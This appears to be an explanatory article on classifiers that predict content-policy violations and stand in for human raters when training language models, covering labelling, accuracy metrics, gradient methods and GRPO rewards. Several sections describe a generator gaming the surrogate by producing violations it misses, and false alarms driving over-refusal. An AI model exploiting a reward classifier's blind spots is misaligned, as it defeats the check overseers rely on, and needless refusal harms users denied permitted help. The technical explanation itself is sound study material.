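# Classifiers that predict policy violations as a substitute for costly evaluation in training language models

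## What a violation surrogate is and why training needs one

A violation surrogate is a learned model that predicts how likely a text is to break a content policy. Companies that build language models use surrogates where they would otherwise need a person, or a slow and expensive model, to judge the text. The policy is the set of written rules on what a model's output may contain, such as a ban on threats or on instructions for making weapons. The generator is the language model that writes the outputs. The reference evaluation is the judgement that the surrogate replaces, made by either trained raters or a much stronger model.

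Surrogates matter most in reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, the generator writes many responses, each response receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A written policy can influence this process only if something scores every response for compliance.

### One response, judged twice

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue agent trained to follow 23 rules. One rule was "Do not offer financial advice", with an exception for general questions about investment. Suppose a user asks where to keep some savings. The agent gives a fair explanation of index funds and then adds, "At your age I would put most of it in one." The exception covers the explanation but probably not the last sentence.

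A trained rater reads the rule and the conversation and decides whether the conversation violates the rule. A surrogate takes the same text and estimates the probability that the rater would find a violation, as a number between 0 and 1, say p = 0.8. It usually doesn't give a reason or identify the offending sentence.

Rating times vary with the question. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that six annotators spent about 50 hours labelling some 7,000 model responses, or roughly 25 seconds per response. They judged whether each response contained substantial content that resolved the user's unsafe request, which is about as easy as such questions get. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 57 seconds, but its annotators judged deliberately hard prompts instead of responses, and each also wrote a sentence on what the user wanted,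 so the two figures are only loosely comparable. Judging a long response under a detailed policy could easily take more time than either.

### The scale that forces the choice

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two generators of seven to eight billion parameters, small by current standards. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at each step the generator wrote 8 responses to each of 32 prompts, for a total of 76,800 outputs per run. A single rater would need about 530 hours to label them at 25 seconds each, or about 1,200 hours at 57 seconds each.

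Human labels for the run would cost roughly $6,000 to $51,000, depending on the rate. The annotators who checked the multilingual safety benchmark *BabelSafe* (2026) earned $12 an hour, and at that wage the run would cost between $6,000 and $15,000. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) gives 8.3 cents per human label for hate speech in TikTok comments, or about $6,400 for 76,800 labels, though comments are much shorter than most model responses. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) estimated that a commercial annotation service would charge 67 cents for a 304-word text. At that price, which is now dated, the run would cost about $51,000. Lee and colleagues paid between $1.60 and $2.20 per run for calls to their surrogate, a commercial judge named Jev that answers a fixed question with a probability.

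A large developer could afford any of these sums, but timing is a harder constraint. Raters cannot work ahead, because the responses at step 2 do not exist until the algorithm has updated the generator on the scores from step 1. The run would have to wait at each of its 300 steps while people read 256 new responses, which would take one rater nearly two hours even at the faster pace. Developers also train more than once. Lee and colleagues made eleven runs with rewards based on Jev's probability alone, and more with other rewards.

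People have produced this many ratings. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports 82,256 ratings of harm from 17 annotators, later 12. But the ratings covered only 5,808 responses, about fourteen ratings each, and all the responses had been generated before the rating began. The fine-tuned judges that Xie and colleagues tested, with seven to eight billion parameters, took around ten seconds on a single graphics processor for a pass over the benchmark's 440 instructions. At that speed, 76,800 outputs take about half an hour. Developers therefore have people rate a few thousand outputs and use a model to generalise from those ratings.

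### How a surrogate is made

Building a surrogate starts with a sample of outputs. If a generator breaks the policy once in a hundred responses, 5,000 randomly chosen outputs contain only about 50 violations to learn from. Builders therefore seek out more informative examples. Glaese and colleagues showed each rater one rule and asked the rater to get Sparrow to break it. Ferrao and colleagues, whose classifier judges prompts, first trained an ensemble of rough classifiers and sent people only the prompts to which the ensemble gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. Both methods yield more information per hour of rating, but the resulting sample no longer resembles ordinary traffic.

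Raters then label the sample against the policy. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), a small team labelled each pair of prompt and response 1 for unsafe or 0 for safe, compared their labels on overlapping subsets, and resolved disagreements by discussion. Larger efforts mix in machine labels. Twelve annotators produced 86,736 annotations for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety classifiers, but they labelled whole dialogues. An unsafe dialogue may consist of a dangerous request and a proper refusal, so *Aegis2.0* used a jury of language models to decide whether the response itself was harmful in every dialogue that people had voted unsafe. These machine labels are among the labels that matter most for a surrogate that scores outputs.

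A surrogate can at best reproduce the reference evaluation, including any faults in its human labels. One such fault is that raters disagree. Researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average was about 0.9 on the simple question in *SORRY-Bench*, but 0.55 on the hard prompts of Ferrao and colleagues. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental-health experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, so a classifier trained on their labels would learn contested judgements as if they were facts. Poor instructions also make labels less reliable. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes raters at OpenAI who preferred responses that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help users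 elsewhere.

The last step is fitting. Let $x_i$ be the $i$-th labelled output, $y_i$ its label (1 for a violation, 0 for compliance), and $p_\theta(x_i)$ the probability that the surrogate with parameters $\theta$ returns. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the cross-entropy as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i \log p_\theta(x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-p_\theta(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

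For any one output, only one of the two terms counts. A violation with a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, and one with a score of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes increase the loss far more than less confident ones. If four raters in five would call a certain kind of output a violation, the expected loss on that kind is lowest when the score is exactly 0.8, which is why the surrogate's output can be read as a probability. This property applies to outputs drawn in the same way as the labelled sample, and minimising cross-entropy does not ensure it for any others.

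### Four forms

Surrogates differ in where the number comes from and in where the rule is kept. Four forms are common, and they overlap somewhat.

The simplest violation surrogate is a language model with a classification head, a small final layer that converts the model's internal representation of a text into a number between 0 and 1. The input doesn't include the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier like this has to infer the rules from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. It is fast and takes little compute to run, but if the developer decides that recommending a savings account no longer counts as financial advice, somebody has to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier.

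A surrogate can also read its probability off a word. The developer puts a question and the output into a language model's prompt, looks at the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" as the next token (the unit of text it produces), and takes

$$p = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}.$$

Sparrow's rule model works on this principle. Its prompt includes the text of the rule, and it was fine-tuned on human labels. Mu and colleagues didn't fine-tune on such labels, but wrote prompts containing a few worked examples and adjusted the wording by hand against 518 completions that researchers had labelled. When the policy changes, the developer can rewrite the question in minutes. The model may not apply the new question correctly, particularly if its fine-tuning covered only the old rules, so the developer needs some fresh labels to check.

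Guard classifiers such as Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are published models that label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm from a list the publisher chose. *GLiGuard* (2026), for example, distinguishes 14 kinds of harm and a benign class. A developer who adopts a guard classifier needs no labels to get started, but the developer's policy has to fit the publisher's categories, which may not cover a rule against financial advice, for example. The mismatch can be subtle. Xie and colleagues asked whether a response fulfilled the user's request, which is close to asking whether it is unsafe but not the same. The guard classifiers they tried agreed with their raters much less than models fine-tuned on that exact question did. The guard's categories also don't change when the developer's policy does. The developer can then fine-tune the guard on new labels,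 look for a different one, or accept the mismatch.

The remaining form is a grader that reads the policy when it is run. Each request contains the full policy text and the output, and a general language model (or one specialised for the task, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard) decides whether the output violates the policy. Developers can change the policy by editing its text. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, describes a set of new policies that OpenAI released as prompts for its existing grader. According to OpenAI, however, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its grader, and a model that reasons through a policy before it answers uses a lot of time and computation. Those demands matter more in training, where each of the 76,800 responses needs a score, than in an occasional check.

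Every form of surrogate still needs human labels. The classification head needs a large number before it works at all. The grader needs a few hundred so that its developer can check whether the latest wording of the policy works as intended.

### What the accuracy figures mean

To turn a probability into a decision, the developer picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and the surrogate flags every output that scores above it. The surrogate can err by passing a violating output, called a miss, or by flagging a compliant one, called a false alarm.

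Recall is the share of violating outputs that the surrogate flags. The missed share is the remainder, so a recall of 90% means a missed share of 10%. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant outputs that the surrogate flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are violations.

These figures are easy to confuse, and when violations are rare the confusion is expensive. Suppose that 1% of outputs violate the policy and that the surrogate has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, which sounds respectable. Out of 10,000 outputs:

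| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Compliant | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Precision is 90 / 585, or about 15%. Roughly six flags in seven are false alarms, because 5% of the many compliant outputs is more than 90% of the few violations. With the same recall and false-alarm rate on a test set where 30% of outputs violate the policy, precision would be 89%. Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of violations in the test set, and a test set enriched with violations can make a surrogate look much better than it is. Precision also falls during training as the generator improves and its violations become rarer, even if the surrogate's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

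The table also gives the missed-violation rate, which is the number of misses divided by all outputs scored, or 10 in 10,000 (0.1%). This rate measures how much harm gets through, and it can move in the opposite direction from the missed share, which is the fraction of the harm that gets through.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violating output scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant one. A value of 1 means perfect ordering, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Only the order of the scores matters, so dividing every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, but the scores could no longer be read as probabilities.

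A surrogate is well calibrated if, among the outputs it scores at about 0.8, about 80% are violations, and likewise for other scores. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which groups outputs by score and averages the gaps between the predicted and observed frequency of violations in each group. On one human-labelled set, Lee and colleagues found an error of 0.014 for Jev, 0.049 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.056 for WildGuard. Good calibration alone does not make a surrogate useful. In the example above, a surrogate that returned 0.01 for every output would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish violations from other outputs.

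Calibration also depends on the proportion of violations, which is higher in the enriched sample than in the model's ordinary outputs. Suppose a surrogate is well calibrated on a sample made up half of violations, and is then applied where only 1% of outputs violate the policy. If nothing but the proportion has changed, a score of 0.9 now corresponds to a true probability of about 8%. A developer who knows both proportions can correct for this, but during training the developer does not know what proportion of the model's outputs violate the policy.

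### Three uses of one score

In a deployed product, a surrogate can block outputs before they reach the user. The trade-off between recall and false alarms at the chosen threshold matters most there, because each false alarm denies a user a legitimate answer. Low precision is tolerable if a more accurate model then checks the flagged content. OpenAI describes using small, fast, high-recall classifiers to pick out content in sensitive areas such as biology, and sending only that content to a slower reasoning model.

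A developer can also use the scores to estimate how often the generator breaks the policy. Individual errors matter less for this estimate than whether false positives and false negatives cancel out. In the example, counting flags would give a violation rate of 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. Averaging the probabilities would give the right rate if the surrogate were calibrated on these particular outputs, but the developer would have to check some of them to know that. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of model safety in South Asian languages, people labelled 3,000 outputs, a 5% sample, to test the language model that judged the rest.

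The third use is to guide training. In the simplest version, each response receives a reward of 1 − p, and the algorithm makes responses with low p more common. Blocking and reporting don't change the generator, though users who run into a filter may rephrase their requests. Training against the surrogate changes the generator, which shifts its outputs away from the distribution the surrogate was fitted to.

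Training against a surrogate can lower its recall even when its parameters don't change. In the example, the surrogate catches 90 of the 100 violations in 10,000 outputs. Suppose training replaces 81 of those 90 with compliant responses but has no effect on the 10 missed violations, which already earn a good reward. The surrogate now catches 9 of the remaining 19 violations, so its recall has fallen from 90% to 47%. The generator is much safer than before, and missed violations are still 0.1% of outputs, but they now make up more than half of the violations that remain.

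Training pushes the generator towards outputs that the surrogate rates as unlikely to violate the policy. These include both compliant responses and violations that the surrogate fails to recognise, and the reward does not distinguish between them. If the unrecognised violations are easier to produce, the generator can increase its reward through the surrogate's errors instead of through compliance, and the missed-violation rate rises. This is called gaming, though the term implies no intent on the generator's part. Lee and colleagues point out that a test on a fixed set of outputs cannot reveal gaming, because it appears only under optimisation. Glaese and colleagues responded to the generator's changing outputs by having people rate outputs from each improved version of Sparrow and adding the new ratings to the training data, which uses some of the human hours that a surrogate is meant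 to save.

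## How the predicted probability enters training

Most surrogates are differentiable. A classification head, for example, is attached to a model that first turns each token of a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and every later step is a smooth function of those numbers. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, can therefore calculate how much p would change if any of those numbers changed slightly. If the calculation could continue into the generator, training could adjust each of the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers p.

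The gradient calculation stops at the sampled tokens. Suppose the generator has written "At your age I would" and gives the next word a probability of 0.6 for "put", 0.3 for "consider" and 0.1 for "wait". A small change in its parameters might turn the 0.6 into 0.59. The response still contains exactly one of the three words, and in nearly all draws it is the same word as before, so the predicted probability p doesn't change. In the few remaining draws, the word switches and p jumps. Neither case gives a usable slope. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) explains that backpropagation cannot pass through a sampling step because the step has no well-defined gradient.

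The average of p over many draws does change smoothly, and this average is what training should lower. Let $c$ be a prompt, $x$ a response, and $\pi_\phi(x \mid c)$ the probability that the generator with parameters $\phi$ writes $x$. With a reward of $1-p$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,1 - p(x)\,\big].$$

The surrogate's parameters stay fixed while the language model trains. Most methods need only the value of $p$ to estimate the gradient of $J$, but some approximately backpropagate the gradient of $p$ through the sampling step.

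### Following the surrogate's gradient

An early way around the break was to leave the tokens alone and adjust the generator's internal state. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, steered GPT-2, a language model with 345 million parameters in the version they used, with classifiers of a single layer and roughly a thousand parameters per attribute. Their method is known as PPLM. Before each new token, it takes the stored internal representation of the text so far, $H$, and adds a correction $\Delta H$, which it improves in small steps:

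$$\Delta H \leftarrow \Delta H + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H)}{\lVert \nabla_{\Delta H} \log p(a \mid H + \Delta H) \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $a$ is the desired attribute, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the gradient's length is normalised. For a violation surrogate, $p(a \mid \cdot)$ would be $1-p$. After three to ten such steps, the model recomputes its next-token probabilities from the shifted state and samples a token. Dathathri and colleagues applied this to toxicity by following the negative gradient of a toxicity classifier.

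PPLM steers the generator without changing its parameters, so it has to repeat the full computation for every new response. It also has to score a token it has not yet chosen, so it feeds the model an average of all the token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate.

The same paper reports that, without constraints, the updates quickly produced unrealistic text that merely fooled the classifier, a weakness that matters for every gradient method. To keep the text realistic, Dathathri and colleagues penalised the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the steered and unsteered models. They also sampled each token from a weighted geometric mean of the two models' distributions.

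Gumbel-softmax, the method that Jang and colleagues introduced, goes further and makes the choice of token itself approximately differentiable. It starts from an exact way to draw a token. For each token $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, draw a random number $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$, where $u_i$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the token with the largest $\log \pi_i + g_i$. This gives the same odds as ordinary sampling, but the randomness now comes from outside the generator. The only remaining obstacle is picking the largest value, which is an abrupt operation. Gumbel-softmax replaces it with a smooth one:

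$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j} \exp\big((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Gumbel-softmax returns a blend of tokens instead of a single token, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how evenly they are mixed. If the random numbers for the three words above are 0.2 for "put", 1.1 for "consider" and −0.3 for "wait", exact sampling picks "consider". With the same numbers, Gumbel-softmax returns 43% "put", 53% "consider" and 4% "wait" at $\tau = 1$, and 11% "put", 89% "consider" and almost no "wait" at $\tau = 0.1$. The surrogate receives the corresponding mixture of embeddings, so p becomes a smooth function of the generator's parameters and backpropagation works end to end.

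A low temperature keeps the blend close to a real word but makes the gradient vary a lot between draws, while a high temperature gives steadier gradients for inputs that look less like text. Jang and colleagues therefore start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a variant, the straight-through estimator, that passes the blend's most likely token to the surrogate and uses the blend only to calculate the gradient. The surrogate then scores real text, but the gradient is calculated for a slightly different input.

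An embedding that is 43% "put" and 53% "consider" matches no word, so a surrogate fitted to real text can't be relied on to score it correctly. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) describes a tradeoff between two errors. If the surrogate scores the blend, the score is unreliable because the blend lies some distance from the nearest real token. Scoring a hard token instead makes the gradient unreliable, because the gradient still flows through the blend, which lies some distance from that token. Both distances grow when the generator's probability is spread across several tokens.

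Their method, EntRGi, combines the blend and the hard token separately at each position. The weight on the hard token is the entropy of the generator's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, divided by the largest possible entropy. EntRGi therefore mostly uses the hard token where the prediction is uncertain and the blend where it is more certain, because the blend is then nearly a real token. Tejaswi and colleagues tested EntRGi on diffusion language models of seven to eight billion parameters, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many positions at once. They also trained the generator on its own guided outputs and report a 70% relative improvement over a common reinforcement-learning method for such models. The guidance came from general reward models, not violation classifiers.

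*GRADE* (Nel, 2026) used straight-through Gumbel-softmax to train an ordinary language model, which writes one token after another. The four-billion-parameter generator was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone, in at most 64 tokens, using a sentiment classifier fitted to 5,000 reviews as the surrogate. After 250 steps, its average score on held-out prompts was 0.76, compared with 0.62 for REINFORCE, the basic score-only method derived below, and 0.51 for PPO, a more elaborate related method. The standard deviation of the gradient was 0.003, compared with 0.050 for REINFORCE. Without the straight-through step, the method was unstable, with a standard deviation of 68.

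These results are weak evidence about compliance. The same classifier provided both the reward and the test score, and Nel reports no other evaluation. The straight-through generator also moved much further from its starting point than the others, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE stayed near zero. The experiment cannot show whether the straight-through generator's good score means that its text became more positive or only that it learned what this classifier rewards.

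Images do not have this difficulty. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a series of steps, and every step is smooth arithmetic on continuous numbers. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, backpropagated a reward through the whole chain of 50 steps into the generator's parameters:

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\, \nabla_\phi\, r\big(\mathrm{sample}(\phi, c, \epsilon)\big),$$

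where $\epsilon$ is the initial noise and $\eta$ the learning rate. The full chain could produce exploding gradients, and following the gradient through only the last step gave the best return for the computation spent. On a classifier of aesthetic quality, they raised the score more than 200 times faster than earlier reinforcement-learning methods had. The images improved at first, but later the generator collapsed to producing nearly the same high-scoring image every time.

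Direct backpropagation needs a differentiable reward. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that a developer whose reward is a black box must first fit a differentiable model to it. Human raters are such a black box, and a violation surrogate is already a differentiable model of their judgments. A grader that writes out its reasoning before it answers is less suitable, because its reasoning consists of sampled tokens, and sampling them breaks the gradient a second time.

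### Using only the score

Reinforcement learning avoids the break by never asking how p depends on the text. Write the objective as a sum over all possible responses, with $r(x) = 1 - p(x)$:

$$J(\phi) = \sum_x \pi_\phi(x \mid c)\, r(x).$$

The reward of a given response does not depend on $\phi$. Training the generator changes how often it writes a response, but not how the surrogate scores it. The gradient therefore falls only on the probabilities:

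$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_x r(x)\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(x \mid c).$$

Nobody can add up this sum, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla_\phi \pi_\phi = \pi_\phi \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi$, and substituting this turns the sum back into an average over responses that the generator actually writes:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\, r(x)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid c)\,\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(x_i)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x_i \mid c).$$

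This is the REINFORCE estimator. It makes each of the $n$ sampled responses more likely in proportion to its reward. The gradient in the formula is that of the generator's log-probability, which is an easily computed sum over the tokens it generated. The surrogate contributes only $r(x_i)$, so it can be a program behind a paid interface, and a human rater could replace it without changing the formula.

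On average the estimate is exactly right, but any single estimate can be far off. With rewards of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the formula makes all four responses more likely, including the one that the surrogate distrusts. Over many batches the better responses win, since probabilities have to sum to 1, but in one batch the update mostly reflects which responses happened to come up. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward. This leaves the average unchanged, because

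$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid c)\,\big] = b\, \nabla_\phi \sum_x \pi_\phi(x \mid c) = b\, \nabla_\phi 1 = 0.$$

If $b$ is close to the average reward, below-average responses now become less likely, and the estimates vary much less.

A second source of noise remains because the reward applies to the whole response. In the savings example, only one sentence out of many gave financial advice, but a low score makes the fair explanation of index funds less likely along with the recommendation. Separating the two takes many other responses, including some that contain the explanation without the recommendation. Jang and colleagues note that the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, so long text responses are harder to learn from.

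In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a text generator against a classifier that distinguished real from generated sentences. They had to choose between an unbiased but noisy gradient estimate and a steadier but biased one. They chose REINFORCE, the unbiased option, and reduced the noise with very large batches, a running average of rewards as the baseline, and a separate score for each token.

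### One group of four responses

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes its baseline from the responses themselves. For each prompt the generator writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response receives an advantage, which states how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(r_j - \mu)^2}.$$

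The advantage then takes the place of the reward in the update. Because developers often take several training steps on one batch, GRPO also limits how far each batch can move the generator. It maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\phi(x_i \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(x_i \mid c)},$$

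where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the generator as it was when it wrote the batch. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a response with a positive advantage stops contributing once it has become 20% more likely. At the first step every $\rho_i$ equals 1, and the gradient is simply REINFORCE with $A_i$ in place of $r_i$. Developers usually subtract a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model as well. None of these additions requires anything further from the surrogate.

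Suppose a generator writes four responses to one prompt, and the classifier gives them violation probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40. If each response's reward is one minus its probability, the average reward is 0.8575 and the standard deviation is 0.151.

| Response | p | Reward 1 − p | Advantage | Pass/fail reward, cut at 0.5 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
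| B | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.60 | −1.70 | 1 | 0 |

With the reward $1-p$, training makes D much less likely and the other three more likely, A most of all. With a pass/fail cutoff of 0.5, all four pass, every reward equals the average, and the generator learns nothing from the prompt. (The advantage formula gives 0/0 here, which implementations treat as 0.) Lee and colleagues found that most of their groups had identical rewards under a pass/fail reward. Moving the cutoff to 0.3 would restore a signal, with an advantage of −1.73 for D and 0.58 for each of the others, but training would not favor A over C.

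Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be exactly the same if the four probabilities were ten times smaller (0.002, 0.005, 0.010 and 0.040). The fourth response would then very probably be compliant, but training would push it down just as hard. Once a generator is mostly safe, many groups will contain only small differences in p, some of them noise in the surrogate, and GRPO will scale these up to the same size as large ones.

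Calibration therefore matters less here than whether the surrogate ranks the responses to a single prompt correctly and spaces their scores sensibly. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025), which uses GRPO with a learned reward for safety, also concludes that an imperfect reward works as long as it preserves the relative ranking. This condition is demanding, because a response with a violation that the surrogate misses can still receive the largest advantage in its group.

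### Selecting responses

A developer can also use the surrogate to choose among finished responses. In rejection sampling, the generator writes a response, and if p exceeds a threshold, the system discards it and tries again. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, this would reduce violations from 1% to about 0.11% and require an average of 1.06 attempts per response. The extra computation becomes large only on prompts where the generator rarely produces a response that passes.

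Best-of-n sampling draws a fixed number of responses, n, and keeps the one with the lowest p. From the group of four above, it would keep A. It uses no threshold and always keeps one response, even if all n are violations. Each response kept requires n generations.

Neither procedure changes the generator, but the selected responses can be used as training data. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats best-of-n and reinforcement learning as two uses of the same reward model. Clark and colleagues describe earlier work on image generation in which researchers sampled from the original model, discarded or down-weighted the low-reward samples, and fine-tuned on what remained. One group repeated this for several rounds, sampling from the updated generator each time. Clark and colleagues consider this repeated procedure a simple kind of reinforcement learning.

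The resemblance is exact for the first update. Fine-tuning on the responses that pass a filter follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\phi}\big[\, \mathbf{1}\{p(x) < t\}\; \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(x \mid c)\,\big],$$

apart from a constant factor, where $t$ is the threshold and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for responses that pass and 0 for the others. This is REINFORCE with a pass/fail reward and no baseline. Rejected responses contribute nothing, so the generator learns what to imitate and receives no direct push away from anything. With a threshold of 0.5, it would imitate all four responses in the example equally, including D.

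A developer can apply the same filter to fine-tuning data from any other source, such as demonstrations by people or outputs of another model. Each example needs a score only once, before training begins, so the surrogate can be slow. Filtering is therefore the easiest place to use a grader that reasons at length.

Selecting among samples can only return responses that the generator already produces. Dathathri and colleagues found that ranking several samples worked about as well as gradient steering for sentiment but much worse for topics, which the unsteered model seldom hit by chance. This limitation usually matters little for policy compliance, since a modern generator complies with the policy on most prompts. It also protects against some of the surrogate's errors, but the protection weakens as the number of samples, n, grows. Suppose one response in 1,000 is a violation to which the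 surrogate assigns a lower violation probability than to any compliant response. Best-of-4 would return such a response about 0.4% of the time, and best-of-64 about 6%.

### Keeping the answers useful

A reward of $1-p$ on its own is easy to maximise. A generator that refuses every request, or returns an empty response, breaks almost no content policy. Developers therefore combine the violation score with a measure of helpfulness $h$, which usually comes from another learned model. The simplest combination is a weighted penalty:

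$$r(x) = h(x) - \lambda\, p(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of helpfulness the developer would give up to avoid a violation that is certain to occur. For example, a prompt might have three plausible responses: a careful answer with helpfulness $h = 0.8$ and predicted violation probability $p = 0.10$, a more forthcoming answer that breaks the policy with $h = 0.9$ and $p = 0.90$, and a refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $p = 0.01$. The careful answer has the highest reward for any $\lambda$ between about 0.13 and 7.8. The answer that breaks the policy has the highest reward below that range, and the refusal does above it.

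The range depends on the surrogate's accuracy. If the surrogate wrongly gives the careful answer a violation probability of 0.60, the refusal already scores higher at $\lambda = 1.2$. False alarms thus lead to over-refusal, where the model declines requests that the policy allows, and a higher penalty makes this worse.

Lee and colleagues avoided a single weight by rewarding different prompts differently. On harmful prompts they used $1-p$. On benign and general prompts, one of their rewards was

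$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h]}{4} - p_{\mathrm{ref}},$$

where $h$ is a helpfulness rating from 0 to 4, $\mathbb{E}[h]$ is its average under the judge's probabilities, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that the response refuses. This requires the developer to know in advance which prompts are harmful. That is easy for a prepared training set but not for prompts on the border.

A weighted penalty also leaves open how many violations the trained generator will commit. A developer who has a limit in mind, say 1% of outputs, can state it as a constraint:

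$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}[h(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[p(x)] \le d.$$

The usual way to solve such a problem is to turn the weight into a variable, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it during training. The generator maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[h(x)] - \lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[p(x)] - d\big),$$

and after each batch the algorithm updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\bar p - d)\big),$$

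where $\bar p$ is the average score in the batch and $\eta_\lambda$ sets the speed. With $d = 0.01$, $\eta_\lambda = 10$ and an average score of 0.04, $\lambda$ rises by 0.3. It keeps rising as long as the average exceeds the limit, and each rise makes violations more expensive for the generator. If the average falls to 0.005, $\lambda$ falls by 0.05 per batch and helpfulness regains some weight. This arrangement needs separate scores for helpfulness and harm. Safe RLHF, a method that Lee and colleagues cite, trains a reward model and a cost model for the two.

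Calibration matters little for the ordering within a GRPO group, but it becomes important again here because the constraint applies to the average of p, not to the true violation rate. If false alarms keep the average at 3% when the true rate is 1%, a limit of 2% makes $\lambda$ rise unnecessarily, and the generator becomes more cautious than the developer intended. Underestimating the rate is worse. If the generator learns to produce violations that the surrogate scores low, the average falls, $\lambda$ falls with it, and the penalty on all violations weakens just when the surrogate has become less reliable.

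Group normalisation complicates both forms. If four responses are equally helpful, $h$ cancels and any positive weight $\lambda$ produces the same advantages, so the choice of weight has no effect on that prompt. If helpfulness varies widely, those differences can outweigh the differences in $p$. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes a variant for image generation that normalises each reward within the group before taking the weighted sum, so that a reward with a larger spread doesn't dominate.

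### Costs, access and exposure to errors

| Route | Needed from the surrogate | Main cost | Noise in the gradient | How the surrogate's errors reach the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering hidden states | Weights, and a classifier that reads the generator's internal state | Several updates for every token of every response | Low, but biased | Directly, though only in the steered response |
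| Gumbel-softmax | Weights, and usually the generator's vocabulary | Memory for both models and their gradients | Low with a straight-through step in GRADE, but biased | Directly, including errors on inputs that are not real text |
| Backpropagation through image sampling | Weights | Backward passes through the sampling steps | Low if cut to the last steps | Directly and fast |
| REINFORCE and GRPO | The number p | Many responses per update | High, reduced by a baseline | Through sampled responses, which training then makes more common |
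| Selection | The number p | n responses for each one kept | No gradient through the surrogate | Through existing responses, more often as n grows |

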